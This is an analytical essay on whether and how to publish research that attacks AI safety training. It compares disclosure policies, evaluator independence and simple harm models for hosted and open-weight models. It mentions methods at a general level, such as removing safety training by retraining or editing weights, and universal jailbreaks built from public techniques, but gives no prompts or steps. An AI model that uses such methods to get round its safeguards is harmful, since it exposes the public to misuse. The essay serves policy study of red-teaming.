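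The group then adds an entry to a public log with the level, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the restriction and the names of the committee members who signed. The publication also lists those names. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or the restriction's continuation past its date. A new committee reviews the challenge, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

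Some of the rules don't suit attack papers well. Navaie sets stricter requirements for higher-stakes claims, meaning claims that a method makes AI safer and claims that will be used to justify deployment or a government decision. A paper showing that a safety method fails might fall into a lower tier. A company whose specialist knowledge is proprietary could then replace the outside expert with its own safety team, and every member of the committee might work for the company.

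The code is a proposal that has had very little testing. Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers against the principles, and a second person independently scored three of them. The two scorers agreed in 83% of 24 cases, and their agreement adjusted for chance was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. This suggests that more than one person can use the scoring system. Navaie reports no trial of the committee, the log or the appeals. The paper calls for a later trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts the code and researchers compare its work with a control group.

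### Conjecture and private-by-default research

Some alignment researchers have long favoured keeping results private by default. The AI company Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in 2022. Under the policy, staff mark every project as secret, private or public. They may share secret projects only with selected people and private ones only with selected groups. They may discuss public projects with anyone, but should use discretion.

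Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* requires each secret or private project to have a document listing who knows about it. The company admits that this list is itself a small security risk. One coordinator has access to every project. This was the chief executive, Connor Leahy, who had declined to release a copy of GPT-2 in 2019. If Conjecture shares a secret or private project with another organisation, that organisation's coordinator also has access to that project.

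Conjecture wanted to stop ideas from speeding up the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), a different concern from attacks on safety training. The company expected some of its staff to come across such ideas because safety research sometimes shows how to make models more capable.

The reasoning still applies, since nobody can take back a published attack either. Supporters of secrecy also reject the excuse that an idea is already public, because repeating it still spreads it to people who missed it. The weight-editing attack spread slowly before a convenient program existed, which somewhat supports their view.

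When Conjecture posted the policy and asked for comments, one reader replied that it mostly described a process. Apart from listing five presumed hazards, it gave staff little help in deciding whether a particular idea was dangerous, and left that decision to project leaders and the coordinator. The complaint is fair, and it matters more for attacks than for most research. A group that kept everything private by default could withhold a jailbreak that a company might have blocked in a week if told about it. It might also have withheld Arditi and colleagues' explanation of refusal, which much later defence research relied on.

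### Withholding as a cover for weak work

When a group says its evidence is too dangerous to publish, readers have to take its word. A group whose attack barely works could make the same claim, as could a company embarrassed by a flaw in its own model. Navaie proposed the committee partly because researchers can otherwise use an exception for information hazards to hide anything they would rather not show.

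Nobody knows how often this happens, since a successful cover-up leaves little evidence. In a preliminary check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found only one that met a basic test of transparency and none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny, so the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%. These figures show that readers often have to trust alignment researchers, but they are not evidence of anyone's motives.

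There is better evidence that evaluators consider companies' reputations. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR said it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. It stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards in future for what companies disclose to assessors and the public. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR said in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently and that it had set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

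Evaluators have reasons to be tactful, because they need companies to give them access to the next model and some of their staff may want jobs at those companies. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's twelve current members have close ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees. A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), finds gaps in AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules. Evaluators have to report whether their staff work for the company at the time of the evaluation, while the journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months.

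In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess the company, but the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was "No". The evaluators don't seem to have hidden the job discussions, since Bak-Coleman's link for this example leads to the assessment's own disclosures, but someone reading only the checklist would have missed them. None of the examples shows that an evaluator suppressed a finding.

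The published parts of Conjecture's policy do almost nothing to answer this objection. The access lists help the company trace a leak, but they don't help an outsider judge the work, and the chief executive, who oversees every secret, has a strong interest in the company's reputation. The problem arises when a group announces a finding but withholds the evidence, since a group that keeps a result entirely secret gains no undeserved credit for it.

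Transluce's 60-day limit makes it harder for a developer to suppress a finding. Transluce also promises specific, representative and reproducible examples, which would expose an attack that worked only once. It may give the developer more detail than it gives the public. A developer with the full details can contradict an exaggerated claim, but it also has good reason to call a sound claim exaggerated, as the argument over Fable 5 showed. The developer is therefore a poor sole judge, and Transluce's policy doesn't provide a neutral one.

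Navaie's procedure comes closest to meeting the objection, because named people have to defend the decision and vetted outsiders can repeat the work. Under the scoring rules, a promise that material is "available on request" earns credit only if the authors explain how to get it. Navaie would also have conferences and funders check papers at random, and have authors publish digital fingerprints of their files so that any later change could be detected. A group that withheld an attack could publish fingerprints too, and prove when it released the files that they were the ones it had tested.

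All this takes time that a small university team may not have. Navaie accepts that the burden could favour rich laboratories, and that a company would fall behind its competitors if it were the only one to adopt the code. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Even with that money, finding an unaffiliated expert for every restricted paper would be slow, and each appeal would need a new committee drawn from the same small field.

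A group can improve its disclosure practices without a committee. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from the Canadian government, recommends withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil a test, but also documenting methods, specifying the exact system tested and reporting uncertainty. An attack paper can leave out every prompt and still state how many attempts the team made, on which version of the model, and who judged the answers. *ADVERSA* withheld its prompts but reported how few conversations it tested, so readers can discount the result accordingly. If a team also gave its prompts to one outside laboratory and published that laboratory's findings, it would be much harder to pass off a weak attack as a dangerous one.

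## What the cases share and where they differ

A research group can write its own disclosure rules, but it cannot control whether anyone can repair a flaw or how soon other people will find it. These two factors account for most of the differences between the cases below.

| Case | Who can fix it | How fast | Does the fix reach every copy? | How easily others find it | Who decides what to publish | Who can appeal |
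|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | The vendor | Usually within 90 days | Only where users install it | Fairly easily, and more so with AI | The finder, under a deadline | The vendor can ask for more time |
| Weak encryption (2026) | Operators, by switching to newer methods | Months or years | No; intercepted messages stay exposed | Two companies found weaknesses separately | The companies, after consulting the US government | No known route |
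| Bird flu papers | Nobody, though vaccines and surveillance help | No date | No | Few laboratories had the skill | Authors and journals, on a US board's advice | The authors got a second vote, and one institution sued over an export licence |
| GPT-2 | Nobody, once the weights were out | Never | No | More than five groups copied it in six months | OpenAI | No route |
| Jailbreaks of hosted models | The developer | Days to months, if it acts | Yes, but variants may still work | Often easily, but nobody has measured it | The researchers, unless they signed a secrecy agreement | No independent body |
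| Fable 5 | Anthropic | About two weeks | Yes, for the reported technique | Unknown | Amazon chose whom to tell; the government decided whether the model stayed online | Anthropic could only negotiate |
| Retraining of open-weight models | Nobody, for released copies | Never | No | Three teams published in one month | The researchers | No route |

A single organisation can repair the flaw within months only in the cases of ordinary software and hosted models. In the other cases, people have argued about whether to publish the details at all.

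### Why publication helps defenders of software

Supporters of publication often borrow their arguments from software security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether these arguments work in other fields. It was written soon after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides had used the software analogy. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", while one of the students who copied the model told the company that software embargoes often last only about a month.

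Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It adds little for attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway or who cannot use it. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. Defenders gain most when publication brings more people to work on the problem, an effective solution exists and the solution is easy to spread.

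Software does well on this test. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Other people also find the same flaw fairly often, so keeping it secret protects users less than it might seem to.

Disclosure helps defenders much less in the case of locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Disclosure helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone protect themselves from nuclear weapons.

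Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse would resemble the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, for example, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, not other benefits of publication such as scientific progress.

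They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They say a researcher should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is the right question for a conference or funder writing rules, but it is less helpful to a team whose rivals have already posted a similar attack.

### Testing the argument on AI models

Shevlane and Dafoe mainly discussed research that gives people new abilities, such as work on text generators. A jailbreak is a flaw in a product, so it resembles a software flaw more than most of their examples do.

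A fix to a hosted model spreads even more easily than a software patch, but it seldom removes the weakness fully. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic acknowledged that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. Jailbreaks also have an unusually wide Goldilocks zone, because almost anyone can paste in a working prompt.

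The developer of a hosted model is its main defender and can get everything it needs from a private report, so the test favours private notice first. The case for publishing later is that it informs people the private report does not reach, such as other companies with the same weakness, academics who build defences and customers choosing a model.

The comparison with master keys is close for open-weight models, but too optimistic. Building owners who learn of a flaw in their locks have reason to replace them, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it will want to use the flaw to remove its safety training.

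Publication can still warn developers and governments before the next release, which Shevlane and Dafoe call sounding the alarm. The warning is worth much less once the problem is widely known. Many people learned something new from the retraining papers of October 2023, but another paper on removing safety training by a known method, this time from a different model, doesn't have the same benefit.

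### Dangerous details, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, where specific details create the risk, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough. A virus's genetic sequence is a data hazard, while the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb was an idea hazard because capable physicists could work out the rest. This distinction helps explain why withholding works better for some parts of a finding than for others.

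A jailbreak prompt or a set of altered weights is mainly a data hazard, so a team can leave it out of a paper and still report the result. The finding that refusal depends on a single feature inside a model is closer to an idea hazard.

Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which someone increases a risk by drawing attention to information that is already public. Attackers have many ways to do harm, and finding the best one takes work. A paper that ranks known jailbreaks by success rate saves them some of that work. This weakens a common defence in attack papers, that the method was already in the literature.

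Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom notes that an adversary who sees someone trying to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Both GPT-2 and the encryption findings of December 2026 attracted attention this way. A group that intends to keep a secret should probably not announce that it has one, unless the announcement gives people something useful to do.

Bostrom still does not recommend secrecy in general. He thinks the best response in many cases is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of knowledge are so much larger. Researchers can also choose not to look for certain things, and when partial information causes the harm, releasing more may help. He warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious the hazards are, so readers can use his paper to identify a risk in publishing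 but not to weigh it.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose attackers who know an unfixed method do 100 units of harm a month. While researchers keep the method secret, attackers have a 10% chance of discovering it themselves at the end of each month, and once they discover it, they don't lose it.

In this example, the developer of a hosted model fixes the flaw after three months. If the researchers publish at once, attackers have the method throughout, and the harm is 3 × 100 = 300. If the researchers wait for the fix, there is no harm in the first month. In the second month there is a 10% chance that attackers know the method, so the expected harm is 10. By the third month the chance is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so the expected harm is 19. The total expected harm is 0 + 10 + 19 = 29.

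An open-weight model never gets a fix, so this comparison covers only the first year. Publishing at once does 100 units of harm a month for 12 months, or 1,200. Publishing after a three-month embargo does 29 units during the embargo and 100 a month for the remaining nine months, or 929.

If the researchers withhold the method all year, the chance that attackers know it in month m is 1 − 0.9^(m−1), which reaches 69% in December. Adding up the twelve months gives 100 × [12 − (1 − 0.9^12) ÷ 0.1], or about 482.

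The table repeats the sums with slower and faster rediscovery.

| Monthly chance of rediscovery | Hosted, published at once | Hosted, published after the fix | Open-weight, published at once | Open-weight, three-month embargo | Open-weight, withheld all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 903 | 64 |
| 10% | 300 | 29 | 1,200 | 929 | 482 |
| 50% | 300 | 125 | 1,200 | 1,025 | 1,000 |

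These figures leave out the benefits of publication. For the hosted model, immediate publication at a 10% rate causes 271 more units of harm than waiting. The paper comes out either way, so the benefit of having it three months early would have to make up the difference. That would take about 90 units of benefit a month, almost as much as the harm. Publication could also make the developer work faster, but the fix would have to arrive within about nine days to bring the harm down to 29 units.

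For the open-weight model, publishing at once leads to 718 more units of harm in the first year than withholding. The two options would be equally harmful if publication cut the harm from 100 units a month to about 40, for example by persuading companies not to rely on the vulnerable model, but that seems a lot to expect from one paper.

Over a longer period, the case for publishing improves. If attackers have a 10% chance of finding the method each month, they take ten months on average. At 100 units of harm a month, secrecy therefore prevents at most 1,000 units of expected harm, however long it lasts, while the benefits of publishing can keep accumulating. If publication led to better defences worth 30 units a month, their total benefit would exceed 1,000 units in under three years. The case for publishing could instead weaken if the method worked on later, more dangerous models and the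 monthly harm grew.

Faster rediscovery reduces the value of secrecy, especially prolonged secrecy. At a rediscovery rate of 50% a month, withholding the open-weight method for a year saves only 200 units, and a three-month embargo would save 175 of them.

### A vendor that waits for a deadline

The calculations for the hosted model assume that its developer will fix the flaw in three months anyway, but some developers do nothing until they have to. If the researchers keep quiet and the developer never acts, the first-year loss is 482 units, the same as for the open-weight model. A three-month deadline that the developer meets reduces the loss to 29 units.

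If the vendor instead misses the deadline and the researchers publish, the harm is 29 units plus 100 for each month until the fix. This is still less harm than a year of silence if the fix arrives within about four and a half months of publication.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. They found that vendors typically release patches later than is best for society, because some of the harm from delay falls on others. A body acting in the public interest should therefore shorten the protected period so that vendors release patches sooner.

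Immediate publication also puts pressure on vendors, but it does a lot of harm in the process. If it makes patching nearly two and a half times as fast, as Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found, a vendor that would otherwise take a year might deliver the fix in about the fifth month. The harm would be about 480 units, nearly the same as the 482 from a year of secrecy. If the vendor would take less than a year without pressure, waiting does less harm than publishing immediately. A threat to publish in three months is better than either, provided the vendor believes it.

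All these calculations assume that attackers will use a published flaw. That is too pessimistic for most software, because attackers ignore nearly all published flaws. Joos (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and confirmed attacks on only 14. The assumption is more reasonable for jailbreaks, which usually take less work to use.

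### Whose access does withholding delay?

The invented example treats attackers as one group and gives defenders no use for the method. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a more detailed model with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can obtain a substitute for what a laboratory withholds. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include small organisations and volunteer programmers, who may have fewer alternatives than a state.

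Commey models the release of whole AI models, not attack methods. A laboratory has four choices: keep the model under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before a public release, release the weights with safeguards, or release them with almost none. Each choice produces benefits and misuse. Releasing the weights also carries a one-time penalty because nobody can recall them.

The arithmetic assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time and does not depend on the other groups. A group with a rate of λ a year still lacks a substitute after t years with probability e^(−λt). If everyone finds the model equally useful, this probability is also the fraction of the model's full usefulness that release adds for the group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so after one year release adds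 0.39 for the adversaries and 0.50 for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who hardly ever find a substitute, gain almost all of the model's usefulness.

Withholding holds back defenders more than the most capable attackers whenever those attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. Laboratories still have reason to withhold some material, because opportunists gain the most from its release and the harm from an irreversible release may outweigh the other considerations.

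The head-start formula is also useful for embargoes. Defenders have to put protection in place before the public release and before adversaries find the attack on their own. With Commey's rates, and defenders who take about five months on average, a three-month head start succeeds about 42% of the time and a one-year head start about 70%. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, even an unlimited head start succeeds only one time in nine.

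At the baseline values, a head start of 1.72 years is slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year limit. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities. When Commey widened the ranges of the inputs, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%.

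The model also assumes that a group either has an adequate substitute or has nothing, and that a laboratory follows its announced plan. Commey lists six inputs that nobody has measured, including how long each side takes to find a substitute and how much protection broader access provides. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which facts matter than for choosing a policy.

Disclosure of attack methods should probably differ between hosted and open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model can receive the method privately, so keeping it from the public need not delay the most important defender. An open-weight model may have defenders all over the world, with no private channel for receiving the method. Full publication would reach them, but it would also reach opportunists, who are least likely to find the attack themselves. Gated access suits open-weight models fairly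 well if the vetting is quick enough for small groups to use.

### How fast attackers find the same method

Much of the disagreement about secrecy concerns how often different people find the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7% of the software flaws in its data were discovered more than once, compared with earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. The figure for Google's Chrome browser was 10.8%. Over 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure.

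This pattern differs from the constant 10% a month in the example. If 10.8% were the chance that attackers ever found the open-weight method, the harm from a year of secrecy would be at most 11 × 10.8, or about 119 units, and the case for withholding would be much stronger.

AI seems to have made duplicate discoveries more common. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimates that people report perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains stable versions of Linux, sees different groups report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Willy Tarreau argues that embargoes now work against security, because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He adds that a determined attacker doesn't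 need the best AI model and can run a small one many times instead.

These observations cover only people who report flaws. Attackers who find flaws keep quiet, so the true rate of discovery is higher by an unknown amount. Findings about software bugs also may not apply well to jailbreaks.

The most relevant evidence on jailbreaks comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. An attacker will therefore probably find one, but not necessarily the one in a researcher's unpublished paper. Keeping that one secret then protects the public less than the example suggests, and blocking it also achieves less because the others remain. Publication mostly helps people who would not have searched for a jailbreak themselves.

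Attackers can also wait for an open-weight substitute instead of finding a jailbreak. Commey cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models match the hacking abilities of hosted models released four to seven months earlier. A criminal who can't jailbreak a hosted model this spring may have an open-weight model of similar ability by autumn, with its safety training removed. For hacking, secrecy about a hosted model's weaknesses may therefore delay attackers by months at most.

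### Whether publication improves defences

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an early sceptical paper on software flaws, found no good data showing that embarrassment led vendors to write safer software, and noted anecdotes of vendors who did not respond to embarrassment. Later evidence that vendors patch published flaws faster doesn't fully answer this, because vendors can patch individual flaws faster without making their software safer in general.

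Under any disclosure rule, reporting a flaw achieves little if the recipient is too busy to fix it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, so the share will probably rise. In the discussion that iTnews covered, Dahlman argued that AI had made flaws much easier to find but not correspondingly easier to patch, and that shorter embargoes could not correct this. Bagnall adds that AI makes it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement. He sees this as a reason for everyone to patch at the same time, which requires some coordination beforehand.

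Publishing attacks on safety training has clearly led to research on defences. It is harder to establish whether it has made deployed models safer, because companies also test their own models. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies are often the defenders most able to discover a weakness without help, which reduces the benefit of publishing it.

A good test would compare the defences researchers build when attack code is public with those they build when access to the same code is gated. If the results were similar, most of the argument for releasing code would no longer hold. Until someone runs that test, gated access seems the better default for code that attacks open-weight models, and publication after a fix seems better for code that attacks hosted ones.

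### Who should be trusted to decide

Each candidate has an interest in the answer. Researchers gain citations and reputation from publishing. Bostrom expects scholars to be biased in favour of their own fields and describes bringing in less prejudiced outsiders as one possible response. Commey explains that companies have mixed incentives. A company that sells access to a hosted model may prefer more restriction than is good for society, while one that gains from wide adoption may release too much, because the harm from misuse falls on other people.

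Governments have information that researchers and companies lack, but they can act before hearing from them. Axios cites a source at Anthropic who says the government told Dario Amodei and other company officials that export controls were coming before the officials had explained how limited the Fable 5 jailbreak was. The government disputes that account of who failed to engage.

Software researchers solved much of this problem by using deadlines instead of a neutral judge. Deadlines work because both sides can tolerate the worst outcome, which is usually publication before a patch. When a jailbreak helps people build weapons, neither publishing the prompt nor keeping it secret forever is acceptable, so somebody has to judge each case.

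Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a modest appeal process in which an independent expert would use published criteria to reassess a jailbreak whose severity the company and the researcher dispute. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include the decision in public statistics. This would help a researcher whose report a company had dismissed. It would not help the company if the researcher wanted to publish too early, or the public if both sides preferred to keep quiet.
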